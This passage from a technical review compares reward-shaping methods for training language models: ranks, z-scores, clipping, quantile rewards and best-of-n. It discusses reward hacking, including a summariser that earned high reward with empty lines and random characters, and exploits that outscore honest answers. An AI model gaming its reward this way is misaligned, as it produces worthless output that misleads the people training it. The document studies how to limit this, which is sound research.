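Ranking also helps by reducing the influence of outliers. One way to measure a response's influence is its share of the squared advantages in its group, which indicates how much of the update's noise comes from it. In the outlier group, the response that scored 9.0 has an 87% share under z-scores and a 29% share under ranks.

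However, ranks are sensitive to small errors. If a slight error in the reward model swaps the responses scoring 1.3 and 1.4, their rank advantages change by 0.57 each, while their z-scores change by 0.04. Ranking therefore protects against one large error but amplifies many small ones. Which kind is more common depends on the reward model, and we can't infer it from the argument that reward models "learn order", because order is least certain when scores are close.

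Ranks also discard the strength of a preference. Taken at face value, the outlier group's scores imply that people would choose the best response over the second-best 99.9% of the time, but the second-best over the third only 52.5% of the time. Ranks treat these two gaps as equal, which can lose useful information even if the scores aren't perfectly calibrated. Sigmoid shaping is a compromise that bounds the reward while preserving some information about the size of the gaps.

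Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorGen*, found a case where discarding the gaps between scores seemed to hurt. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 24 jokes per prompt, which an AI judge scored by comparing every pair. They used supervised fine-tuning with weights that grew exponentially with the advantage. In a test on 50 headlines, the version with z-scores was rated 1,093 and the version with ranks 955, which corresponds to the z-score version winning about 69% of direct comparisons.

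They conclude that forcing quality into a symmetrical pattern destroys useful information. Their scores came from many comparisons of each joke, so the gaps between scores were probably more informative than those from an ordinary reward model. But the rank version also used a narrower range, from −1 to 1. If the weights are e^A, the best joke gets about 7 times the weight of the worst, compared with 28 times for evenly spaced z-scores. The rank version may have done worse partly because it gave bad jokes relatively more weight in training. Neither version beat plain fine-tuning on the better jokes, which reached 1,145.

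### Whitening and clipping

Developers can control the scale of rewards in simpler ways, such as z-scoring, also called whitening. GRPO z-scores rewards using the mean and standard deviation of each group, but a developer can also use those of a whole batch, or fix both once before training.

Harðarson, Loftsson and Ólafsson (2025), in *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization*, fixed them at the start. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to summarise rulings of Iceland's supreme court. In early PPO runs, the policy quickly learned to get high rewards with empty lines, random characters and incomplete words, and the KL divergence rose sharply. After they whitened the rewards, training became much steadier, but the policy learned slowly.

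It is unclear whether the summaries improved after PPO. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with lawyers' own summaries, fell from 0.283 to 0.269. But when a legal expert ranked five models' summaries of 25 rulings, the model trained with PPO had the best average rank, 2.20, just ahead of the same model before PPO, at 2.36.

Fixed whitening preserves the order and relative spacing of the scores, so if random characters scored highest before, they still did afterwards, and whitening cannot have removed the reason for the hacking. In the penalised objective, dividing the rewards by their standard deviation s is equivalent to multiplying β by s. If the raw scores had a standard deviation of 5, whitening would have made the KL penalty five times as strong relative to the reward. It would also have given the critic smaller numbers to predict. Either change could explain why training was steadier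 and slower, although Harðarson and colleagues attribute the slowness to PPO's cautious updates.

Clipping caps extreme values, and its effect depends on whether it comes before or after z-scoring. In the outlier group, clipping the z-scores at ±2 lowers the best response's advantage to 2.00 but leaves the second-best at −0.26, because the outlier has already distorted the mean and standard deviation. The advantages then add up to less than zero, so on balance training lowers the probability of the group's responses. Capping the raw rewards at 2.0 before z-scoring works better, giving the best response +2.06, the second-best +0.71 and the worst −1.30.

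Capping the scores has close to the same effect as ranking them, and it keeps the spacing of the scores below the cap. But unlike ranking, it requires choosing a cap, and one that suits one prompt may be too high or too low for another, because a reward model's scores can have a different offset for each prompt. If all eight responses to a prompt score above the cap, they tie and the policy learns nothing from them.

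### Fitness shaping in evolution strategies

Replacing scores with ranks is an old technique in evolution strategies, a family of optimisation methods that try many random variations of a solution and move towards the better ones. A variation's score is called its fitness, and transforming these scores is called fitness shaping.

Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, describe a version that samples λ candidate solutions from a probability distribution and uses their fitness as REINFORCE uses rewards. They replace the fitness of the k-th best candidate with a utility,

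u_k = max(0, log(λ/2 + 1) − log k) / S − 1/λ,

where S is the sum of the max(…) terms over all candidates. The purpose is the same invariance to increasing transformations that ranks provide in RLHF.

For eight candidates, the utilities are 2.00, 0.85, 0.17, −0.31 and then −0.68 for each of the last four, when rescaled so that the best gets +2. The formula rewards the very best candidates and does not distinguish among the worse half. *Non-Differentiable Supervised Learning with Evolution Strategies and Hybrid Methods* (2019) uses the same formula to train neural networks. Wierstra and colleagues found that the formula's exact shape mattered little as long as it depended on ranks and favoured better candidates. They mention a straight line as an alternative, which is the shape of the GOPO formula.

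Researchers working on evolution strategies also adopted ranks partly to limit the effect of outliers. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) explains that extreme fitness values can distort the gradient, making the search settle too early or become numerically unstable. It reports that rank-based shaping worked best on various problems. In 2017, Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI used ranks to train neural networks that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. Their paper, *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, reports that ranking removed the influence of outliers and made the search less likely to get stuck in a poor solution early on. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) presents both ranks and z-scores as common choices in this field.

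The technique corresponds to group rank because it compares each candidate with others from the current distribution. *Natural Variational Annealing for Multimodal Optimization* (2025) explicitly defines shaped fitness in terms of a candidate's quantile under the current search distribution, so the same candidate's utility falls as the search improves.

This experience applies only partly to RLHF, for two reasons. First, evolution strategies can use large populations, and Salimans and colleagues spread theirs over as many as 1,440 parallel workers. On GOPO's scale, the noise in a middling candidate's advantage is 0.06 in a population of 1,000, compared with 0.76 in a group of eight. Second, fitness is usually what the researcher wants, such as the score in a game, so its order is right by definition, even though its scale may be awkward. A reward model can rank the wrong response first.

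## What does a rank-based reward do to the policy it trains, in theory?

At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, each response's probability is its probability under the anchor multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by a per-prompt constant Z(x). With raw scores as the reward, the shape of this optimum differs from prompt to prompt and can depend heavily on a few extreme scores. If the reward is instead the response's quantile under a reference policy, and that policy is also the anchor, the optimum has the same shape for every prompt, and β alone determines its win rate and KL. Group ranks have no such optimum, but training on them can still converge, and the resulting policy is more extreme.

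### The optimum for a reference quantile

Suppose that no two responses tie. By definition, a tenth of the reference policy's responses then have a quantile below 0.1, half have one below 0.5, and so on. The reward is therefore uniform on [0, 1] under the reference policy, whatever the prompt and whatever the reward model's scale, and

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(q/β) dq = β(e^(1/β) − 1).

Writing c for 1/β, the quantiles of the optimal policy's responses have density

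f(q) = c·e^(cq)/(e^c − 1).

The average of q is the policy's win rate against the reference policy, and the average of log f(q) is its KL divergence from it:

win rate = 1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c

KL = c · (win rate) − log[(e^c − 1)/c].

At β = 0.2 the policy wins about 81% of comparisons at a KL of 0.65 nats, and at β = 0.05 it wins 95% at 2.0 nats. For small β the formulas simplify to a win rate of 1 − β and a KL of log(1/β) − 1, so halving β halves the share of comparisons the policy loses and raises the KL by about 0.7 nats.

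Raw scores spread the KL less evenly, because how far the policy moves on each prompt depends on the scale of the reward model's scores there. If the reference policy's scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the optimum has a KL of s²/(2β²). At β = 1, a prompt with s = 0.5 has a KL of 0.125 nats and a win rate of 64%, while a prompt with s = 2 has a KL of 2 nats and a win rate of 92%.

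Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, prove that no other policy has a higher win rate at the same KL. This is because the win rate is the average quantile, so maximising it under a limit on KL is the same problem as maximising the penalised objective with the quantile as reward. In practice, the quantiles come from the scores of a reward model, which is a proxy, so the theorem applies to the win rate measured by that model.

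### Best-of-n sampling comes very close

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses from the reference policy, uses only the order of the scores, so it is a rank-based method too. The chance that all n responses have quantiles below q is qⁿ, which gives the winner the density nq^(n−1). Averaging as before,

win rate = n/(n + 1)

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With n = 4, the win rate is 80.0% at 0.64 nats, where the optimum is 80.4%. With n = 19, it is 95.0% at 2.0 nats, almost equal to the optimum. Gui and colleagues found the largest gap at n = 2, where it is still less than one percentage point.

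Using log q as the reward instead of q gives a density proportional to q^(1/β), which is exactly best-of-n with n = 1/β + 1. The two rewards give nearly the same policy when β is small, because nearly all of the policy's responses then have quantiles close to 1, where log q is almost the same as q − 1. Matrenok and colleagues prove more generally that, for small β, a large class of increasing transformations of the quantile leads to the same optimum once β is rescaled. The shape of the transformation at lower quantiles makes little difference, because a strongly optimised policy rarely produces responses there.

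Both best-of-n formulas assume that the n responses are all different. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that the formulas are upper bounds. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The KL cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n, whereas the formula gives 3.6 nats at n = 100. The win rate cannot exceed 75% if ties count as half. The error in the KL is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response, so the formulas are accurate for long responses, where that probability is tiny. The formulas and the constant Z can be far off for short answers or for rewards that only mark an answer right or wrong.

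### Quantile Reward Policy Optimization

A known Z makes a simpler kind of training possible. Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives

β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] = r(x, y) − β log Z(x).

If Z is known, the right-hand side is a numerical target for each response, and a model can learn it by ordinary regression. But Z is usually unknown, and Matrenok and colleagues calculate that, for normally distributed scores and β = 0.1, estimating it would take about 10⁴⁰ samples, because the average depends on extremely rare high scores. DPO avoids the problem by comparing two responses to the same prompt, so that Z cancels. REBEL also avoids it, by fitting differences in reward.

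Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) replaces r with the quantile and Z with its exact value. For each response in a dataset it minimises

(q − β log Z − β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)])².

At the start of training the log-ratio is zero, so a response becomes more likely only if its quantile exceeds β log Z, which is 0.77 at β = 0.1 and 0.95 at β = 0.01. If the training responses come from the reference policy, the method therefore lowers the probability of 77% or 95% of them, and where that probability goes depends on how the network generalises. Matrenok and colleagues saw this risk in practice when, with small β, the model improved quickly at first and later deteriorated sharply. Yet their best chat results came from β = 0.0003, where the formula puts the optimum about 7 nats from the reference policy.

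They trained 225 models with each of four methods, using the reward model ArmoRM, and chose the best by its reward on held-out prompts. The fourth method, SimPO, is a variant of DPO that adjusts for length and drops the reference policy. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent, corrected for answer length.

| Model and dataset | Before | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
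| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 18.1 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 18.1 | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 27.6 | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 27.2 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO was clearly ahead for Llama and about level with SimPO for Mistral. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, QRPO raised Llama's score from 20.9% to 32.7%, while DPO reached 30.2% and REBEL 26.1%.

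AlpacaEval's judge did not supply the training reward, so these are real gains in judged quality, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of using quantiles. REBEL is the closest comparison because it uses the raw scores, but it also trains on pairs, so QRPO's advantage could come from having a target for each single response rather than from quantiles.

The same doubt applies to length bias. In the Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, DPO and SimPO learned to favour longer answers and QRPO did not. But neither did REBEL, so the likelier cause is the one Matrenok and colleagues suggest, that ArmoRM's scores already correct for length and turning them into preferences loses that correction. On UltraFeedback, QRPO's Llama model won 65.6% of comparisons before length correction and 49.8% after, which suggests that its answers had become much longer.

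### When errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) makes the clearest theoretical case for bounding a reward. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper defines the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the reward model's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0.

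They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target average proxy reward, some policy reaches it at a KL as close to zero as you like. The policy raises the average by producing extreme scores on rare occasions. Suppose the chance that a reference response scores above x is x^(−3), so only one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time raises the average score by about 15 points, at a KL of 0.15 nats. Producing scores above a million once in 100,000 responses gives the same 15 points at a KL of 0.0003 nats. If the chance were e^(−x) instead, scoring above 1,000 in 1% of responses would require a KL of about 10 nats, and getting the same gain from higher but rarer scores would not lower the KL.

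If true quality is light-tailed, a policy at almost zero KL must have almost the same average quality as the reference policy. Heavy-tailed errors therefore allow unlimited proxy reward with no gain in quality, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. In the formula for the optimal policy, Z is infinite for every β, so no penalty is strong enough to give the objective a maximum. The theorem shows that policies with almost zero KL and arbitrarily high proxy reward exist, but not that training would find one. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both proxy reward and KL.

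If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the optimum's true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring one was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would be 13 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 points. These results suggest that heavy tails do not explain the over-optimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured, although Kwa and colleagues tested only two open reward models, both from 2023, and their search could have missed worse cases. They suspect instead that the independence assumption fails because the features that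 earn undeserved reward also make responses worse.

### What a bound guarantees

A quantile cannot exceed 1, so the proxy reward is bounded. Because the reward is uniform under the reference policy, a policy's win rate can exceed 50% by at most √(KL/6), where KL is its divergence from the reference policy. At 0.0003 nats, that is 0.7 percentage points, whereas the heavy-tailed raw reward could rise without limit at the same KL.

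Fixing β also limits how much the optimum can increase the probability of any response, which is a more useful guarantee than the first. The density f(q) is largest at q = 1, where it is approximately 1/β, so at β = 0.05 the optimum makes no response more than 20 times as likely as the reference policy does. If the reference policy produces an exploit once in a million responses, the optimum produces it no more than 20 times in a million. With raw scores, fixing β does not by itself set such a limit.

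None of this guarantees that the trained policy's responses are good. Suppose that 1% of the reference policy's responses contain an exploit that makes them worthless, and that the reward model scores these above everything else but orders all other responses correctly. It would then order about 98% of random pairs correctly, which is far more than real reward models do. The table shows how the optimal policy changes as β falls.

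| β | KL (nats) | Win rate by proxy | Share of exploits | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 81% | 5% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 90% | 10% | 81% |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 95% | 18% | 78% |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 98% | 39% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 99% | 63% | 37% |

The true win rate rises and then falls, as the gold score did in the over-optimisation experiments, even though the reward stays within [0, 1]. This decline does not show up in the proxy win rate.

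Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove results of this kind for best-of-n. They measure a reward model's error by how often it misorders two typical responses, so rescaling the scores does not change the error. If this error is small, best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the best win rate that any method could guarantee. If n is too large, reward hacking returns. To prevent this, they penalise a response's probability where it exceeds a set multiple of its probability under the reference policy, and they prove that the performance of this modified method does not decay as n grows. They also show that a small ordering error does not ensure a high average true reward, since a few misordered responses can have extremely low true reward.

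Bounding a reward is a disadvantage when its extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward is profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and clipping the reward would leave the agent with no incentive to account for the largest gains and losses.

### The order stays the same

Every strictly increasing transformation of the reward leaves the highest-scoring response in first place. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) explain in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* that GRPO always gives a higher advantage to a response with a higher reward within its group, so if an exploit outscores an honest answer, the update favours the exploit. Changing the spacing of the scores can change how strongly the policy prefers the exploit, but cannot reverse the preference.

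A different bounded reward shows how much the penalty strength β matters. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) replaces the score r with log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a reference response that is already good enough. This reward is nearly linear in r far below r_ref and flattens out towards zero above it. Suppose people would prefer one response to the reference response 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, raw scores make the optimum favour the second over the first by an extra factor of 10, and transformed scores by a factor of 1.01. An exploit with an enormous score still ranks first, but it can gain at most a factor of 2^(1/β) over the reference response, which is 2 at β = 1 and 1,024 at β = 0.1.

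To rank the exploit lower, the reward has to contain different information. Umer and colleagues use a preference model that compares responses along three learned dimensions, and they z-score each dimension separately within the group before adding them up. An exploit that gains on one dimension then loses overall if its weighted losses on the others are larger. Whether that happens depends on the preference model, and an exploit that does well on every dimension would still win.

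### A fading push and a constant one

As a policy improves on its reference policy, the reference quantile separates good responses from better ones less and less. If the reference policy's scores follow a standard normal distribution, scores of 2, 3 and 4 have quantiles of 0.977, 0.9987 and 0.99997. Moving from 2 to 3 raises the quantile by 0.021, but moving from 3 to 4 raises it by only 0.0013. Matrenok and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest updating the reference policy. But this compression also reduces the policy's incentive to pursue very high scores, where a reward model is least trustworthy. Z-scoring the rewards, as in standard GRPO, undoes the compression unless the estimated quantiles tie.

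Group ranks never fade. The best of eight responses gets +2 and the worst −2 in the last step as in the first, unless the responses tie. Where training ends can be worked out for the simplest case: a fixed anchor, many samples, no clipping, and a policy flexible enough to take any distribution. Let u be a response's quantile under the current policy, which is its expected group rank on a scale from 0 to 1. Training stops when u − β log(π/π_ref) is the same for every response. Since π/π_ref is the rate at which u rises with the reference quantile q, this is a differential equation, and its solution is

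π/π_ref = K/[1 − (1 − e^(−c))q], with K = (1 − e^(−c))/c and c = 1/β.

The win rate against the reference policy is the same as before, 1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c, but the KL is now c/2 + log K, which grows in proportion to 1/β instead of log(1/β). The next table applies both rewards to the example with 1% exploits.

| β | Proxy win rate, both | KL, reference quantile | KL, group rank | True win rate, reference quantile | True win rate, group rank |
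|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 81% | 0.65 | 0.88 | 77% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.30 | 2.70 | 81% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 2.00 | 7.00 | 78% | 19% |

When responses are ranked within a group sampled from the current policy, a response needs a higher score to keep its rank as the policy improves, so training shifts probability further towards the highest-scoring responses. At β = 0.05, the highest-scoring response can become 24 million times as likely as under the reference policy, compared with 20 times when the reward is the response's quantile among the reference policy's responses. An exploit that outscores all other responses and starts at one response in a million would end up in 31% of them, provided that training ever sampled it.

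A larger β would reduce the difference but not remove it. At 2.0 nats, group ranks reach a proxy win rate of 88%, compared with 95% for the reference quantile. GOPO's advantages span 4 units rather than 1, so its β of 0.2 corresponds to 0.05 in the table. Real runs stop long before these end points. The calculation shows which way each reward pushes the policy, but not how far a given run will go.

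### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

Group ranks belong to a wider class of rewards, in which one response's reward depends on the others in its group. A response then affects the group's total reward in two ways: through its own reward and through its effect on the others' rewards. The true gradient of the average reward gives both effects a weight of 1. Gao, Shi and colleagues show that GRPO instead gives the second effect a weight of −1/(G − 1), because it subtracts the group's mean, which includes the others' rewards. A response is therefore penalised for raising the others' rewards. In effect, GRPO trains the policy to produce responses that beat the rest of their group, in what the paper calls a zero-sum tournament.

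For most such rewards this is a fault. In groups of two, a bonus for differing from the other responses raises both rewards equally, so it cancels completely. GRPO keeps a third of the bonus's proper weight in groups of four, and three sevenths in groups of eight. Gao, Shi and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to reproduce the spread of answers that people in different countries gave to survey questions. With two samples per question, GRPO collapsed onto the most common answer, and the squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Their corrected method, Team-GRPO, gives the second effect its full weight and lowered the error to 0.08.

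With a rank-based reward, learning comes only from competition between responses. One response can rise in rank only if another falls, so the two effects cancel and the true gradient of the average rank is zero. Team-GRPO would therefore learn nothing from ranks, whereas GRPO does learn from them, even though its update is not the gradient of any objective. GRPO's progress is visible only in the raw scores.

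Combining ranks with other rewards therefore needs care. If a developer adds within-group win rates to an ordinary reward, such as a deduction for length, GRPO gives the win rates G/(G − 1) times their intended weight, which is 14% too much in groups of eight and double in groups of two. If the developer ranks the total instead, a diversity bonus still has no effect in groups of two, because both responses receive the same bonus and their order stays the same.

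## What have experiments with rank-based and bounded rewards found?

Policies trained on group ranks have reached a given reward in fewer steps than policies trained on z-scores. Ranking also made the advantages larger, which may explain part of the speed-up. Few experiments with rank-based or bounded rewards tested for reward hacking, and most of those used bounded rewards that keep some of the spacing between scores. The benefits of these bounded rewards were large with PPO but small with GRPO.

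### Group ranks against z-scores

Choi and colleagues compared GOPO with standard GRPO on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Both methods used the same learning rate and 128 prompts per training step, with eight responses per prompt. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, continuing chats, and following instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. Open reward models supplied the scores.

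For summaries and chats, OpenAI's GPT-5 compared responses from the two policies after the same number of training steps. It chose a winner on each of five criteria (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), and the response that won most of them won the comparison. The table shows GOPO's win rate, averaged over all checkpoints and three sampling temperatures. It also shows when GOPO's reward on held-out prompts reached GRPO's final level.

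| Model | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, chat | Step that matched GRPO, summaries | Step that matched GRPO, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55% | 51% | 250 of 500 | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 53% | 53% | 125 of about 250 | 175 of about 250 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57% | 53% | 100 of 200 | 125 of 200 |

GOPO's lead is small but fairly consistent. Individual win rates ranged from 46% to 62%, and 22 of the 168 were below 50%. For the 4B model's summaries, the average win rate fell from 55% in the first half of training to 51% in the second, as one would expect if GOPO mainly learned faster and GRPO was catching up.

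With GPT-5 as the judge, GOPO's policy at the matching step also won 50–53% of comparisons against GRPO's final policy, so the two methods produced responses of about equal quality at equal proxy reward. If using ranks had substantially reduced reward hacking, GOPO's responses should have been clearly better, unless neither run had gone far enough for much hacking to occur.

GPT-5 did not supply the training reward, so its judgments are a more trusted measure of quality than that reward. But it compared the two trained policies with each other and not with the initial model. Both policies could have been getting worse while GOPO kept winning 55% of comparisons, so the comparison did not test for reward hacking.

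In the instruction-following task, the 1.7B model's best GOPO checkpoint scored higher than its best GRPO checkpoint at every sampling temperature, and it came earlier in training. Comparing only the best checkpoints hides any later decline. Choi and colleagues also suggest that using ranks leads to fewer unsupported details. In one of their examples, a dieter mentions still drinking coffee. GRPO's summary wrongly says the dieter avoids caffeine, while GOPO's says the dieter has ruled out caffeine as a cause. A few chosen examples cannot show how common such differences are.

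### How much of the speed-up comes from larger updates?

Choi and colleagues describe learning from ranks as more stable, yet they also prove that GOPO's gradients are noisier than GRPO's. Let X_i be the gradient that response i contributes, so that the update for one prompt is the average of A_i X_i over the group. If the errors in these contributions are uncorrelated and have variance σ², the variance of the update is

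(σ²/G) · (A_1² + … + A_G²)/G.

The method of computing advantages therefore affects the noise only through their mean square. For z-scores this is always 1. GOPO's advantages are evenly spaced from −2 to 2, and their mean square is

4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)).

The result is 4 in groups of two, 1.71 in groups of eight, and close to 1.33 in very large groups. In these experiments, ranks therefore raised the variance by 71% and the typical size of the noise by 31%.

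This increase comes from the choice of ±2 as the limits, not from ranking. Dividing the ranks by 1.31 would give advantages from −1.53 to +1.53, with a mean square of 1 and no extra noise. Multiplying GRPO's z-scores by 1.31 would add as much noise as GOPO does. A constant factor enlarges the useful part of the gradient along with the noise, so the updates become larger but no less accurate.

Larger updates move the policy away from its starting point faster, and Choi and colleagues found that KL rose faster under GOPO. In plain gradient ascent, making advantages 31% larger acts like raising the learning rate by 31%. As a rough estimate, GOPO would then need only 76% as many steps as GRPO even if ranking itself had no effect. That would account for about half of the saving on summaries and most of the saving on chats.

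The estimate depends on the optimiser. Adam, a common choice for language models, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, which cancels any constant factor in the gradient. With Adam, the KL penalty would still be 24% weaker relative to the reward, but the steps would not be systematically larger, so more of the speed-up would have to come from ranking.

A fair comparison would give both methods advantages with the same mean square or evaluate their policies at equal KL, but Choi and colleagues did neither. They used KL only to decide how long to train the two larger models, stopping when GOPO's KL reached the level the 1.7B model had reached after 500 steps. KL grew faster under GOPO, so the GRPO policy had usually drifted less at the same step.

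Their defence of GOPO's stability concerns large groups. Suppose that no response's contribution X_i is longer than C. They prove that the reward gradient under ranks is then never longer than 2C, whatever the group size, while their limit for z-scores grows like √log G. But that limit is loose, because it treats every response as if it had the largest advantage in the group. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a tighter one:

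length of update ≤ √(mean of A_i²) · √(mean of ‖X_i‖²) ≤ C,

because the mean square of z-scores is 1. GRPO's gradient therefore stays bounded as well, and its limit is half of the one they prove for GOPO. Ranks do reduce how much a single outlier can contribute, but this argument does not show that they make training more stable in large groups.

### Win rates in image generation

*Pref-GRPO* (2025), a study of text-to-image models, comes closer to isolating the effect of ranking and also examines reward hacking. When the researchers trained directly on scores from a reward model called UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards a dark style. The paper's main method replaces these scores with judgments from a model that compares images in pairs. Because this changes the information in the reward as well as its form, the researchers added a controlled test. They kept UnifiedReward, used its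 scores to compare every pair of images in a group, and set each image's reward to the share of comparisons it won.

Without ties, the image with rank ρ in a group of G wins a share (G − ρ)/(G − 1) of its comparisons, so its win rate is its group rank on a different scale. Standard GRPO would then z-score the win rates, giving them a mean square of 1. The result is equivalent to GOPO without the larger advantages.

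Using win rates substantially reduced the drift towards dark images. Since the reward model was the same, *Pref-GRPO* attributes the improvement to relative comparison. This is the most direct evidence that group ranks can reduce reward hacking, but it concerns one visible symptom in image generation and may not apply to text.

The reason for the improvement is less clear. Ranking cannot have removed the incentive to make dark images, because an image that scored higher for being dark would still have ranked higher. Perhaps a few dark images scored far above the rest of their groups. Z-scores would then have made only those images more likely, while ranks would also have favoured the better ordinary images.

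### When the gaps between scores matter

Discarding the gaps between rewards can also do harm, as it seemed to in Ajayi and Mitra's joke-writing experiment. They tried ranks because a few excellent jokes raised each group's average, leaving the median joke with an advantage of −0.48. Ranks moved the median advantage to zero, but the resulting model was rated 138 points lower. They argue that ranks discarded information about how strongly the judge preferred one joke to another.

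A second pair of models in the same ranking, which wrote out their reasoning before the joke, gives less support to that argument. The rank version was rated 950 and the z-score version 957, a difference well within the margin of error, so ranks hurt in only one of the two comparisons.

Neither comparison corrected for the narrower range of the rank advantages. A softmax function converted the advantages into training weights, and lowering its temperature from 1 to 0.6 for the rank version would have equalised the spread.

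The experiment did not test for reward hacking, and its design made it unlikely. The models learned from a fixed set of jokes, so they could not explore new ways to get high rankings from the judge. The main judge of the results, Llama 3.3 70B, had also ranked the training jokes. On 60 pairs of jokes that three people also judged, it agreed with the human consensus 58% of the time.

### Dividing noisy scores into levels

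Patel and colleagues' method, ODRPO, splits an AI judge's score into a series of pass-or-fail tests. Responses that differ by several levels are still further apart than responses that differ by one, so the method keeps more than the order of the scores.

The ODRPO experiments used two Qwen models trained on UltraFeedback, a varied set of instructions, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. The baselines were GRPO, which divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, and MaxRL, which divides it by the mean instead. The table shows scores in percent, first for the baseline and then for the version of ODRPO that gives most weight to levels around and above the group's median.

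| Model and baseline | FACTS | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | 19.0 → 20.0 | 56.9 → 58.1 | 64.8 → 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MaxRL | 14.2 → 16.3 | 53.2 → 57.2 | 66.1 → 64.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, GRPO | 12.2 → 13.0 | 55.3 → 56.4 | 65.2 → 65.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, MaxRL | 11.7 → 13.3 | 55.3 → 56.0 | 64.3 → 66.4 |

FACTS measures whether answers are faithful to a supplied document, and AlpacaEval gives a length-adjusted win rate against the model before training. Google's Gemini models judged both. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions. Most scores improved only slightly. The paper's headline gain of 14.8% is the relative increase in the FACTS score, which rose from 14.2% to 16.3%.

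Patel and colleagues attribute the gains to better protection from the judge's random errors, but some of their own results make this doubtful. In one experiment, the judge scored each response up to 32 times, and the most common score became the reward. This should remove much of the randomness and bring MaxRL closer to ODRPO, but ODRPO stayed ahead. MaxRL's best AlpacaEval result was 54.6%, with 16 scores per response, whereas ODRPO reached 57.2% with one score and 59.8% with 32.

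The other result is that ODRPO without weights averaged 47.8% over the three benchmarks, compared with GRPO's 46.9%, and its 59.3% on AlpacaEval beat both weighted versions. This version can make a single inflated score stand out even more than z-scores do, so it should have done worse than GRPO if protection from such scores were the main benefit.

ODRPO may still make training steadier. GRPO's reward crashed about 60% of the way through one run, while the ODRPO runs kept improving. But a crash in the proxy reward is different from reward hacking, which Patel and colleagues did not test for directly, although the Gemini judges were independent of the training reward. They also told the training judge to give its lowest score to attempts to game it with padding, flattery or empty formatting, so every method had some protection against hacking.

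All runs used a KL coefficient of 0.001. ODRPO normalised its advantages again over each batch, which should have kept its updates from being systematically larger. However, the researchers did not compare the methods at equal KL.

They also give a theoretical reason to prefer ODRPO. When there are more than two possible scores, GRPO's average update is not the gradient of any objective, so there is no single quantity that training steadily improves. Their counterexample uses groups of two, where z-scores and ranks differ only in scale, so it applies to GOPO as well. In large groups, unweighted ODRPO with GRPO's normalisation does have an objective:

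J = (2/π) · Σ_m Δ_m · arcsin √P_m,

where P_m is the probability that a response reaches level m, and Δ_m is the difference between that level and the one below. The guarantee does not cover the runs in the table, however, because the median-based weights and the batch normalisation both break it.

### Caps and the log-sigmoid reward

Researchers were already using bounded rewards against reward hacking before these rank-based methods appeared. *ODIN* (2024), which studied policies that learn to write longer answers without improving them, tested the simplest version, clipping rewards to between −c and c. It compared AI judges' scores at equal response length, so a policy could not look better merely by writing more. A well-chosen c improved the results, but c = 1 was too tight and hindered learning. The researchers concluded that clipping needs careful tuning and instead trained a reward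 model that separates length from quality.

In the same year, Wang and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid reward, log σ(r − r_ref), which flattens out once a response scores well above a reference response. They used PPO to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful or harmless. They repeated the training with many KL penalty strengths, which let them compare policies at equal KL, as few of the other studies did.

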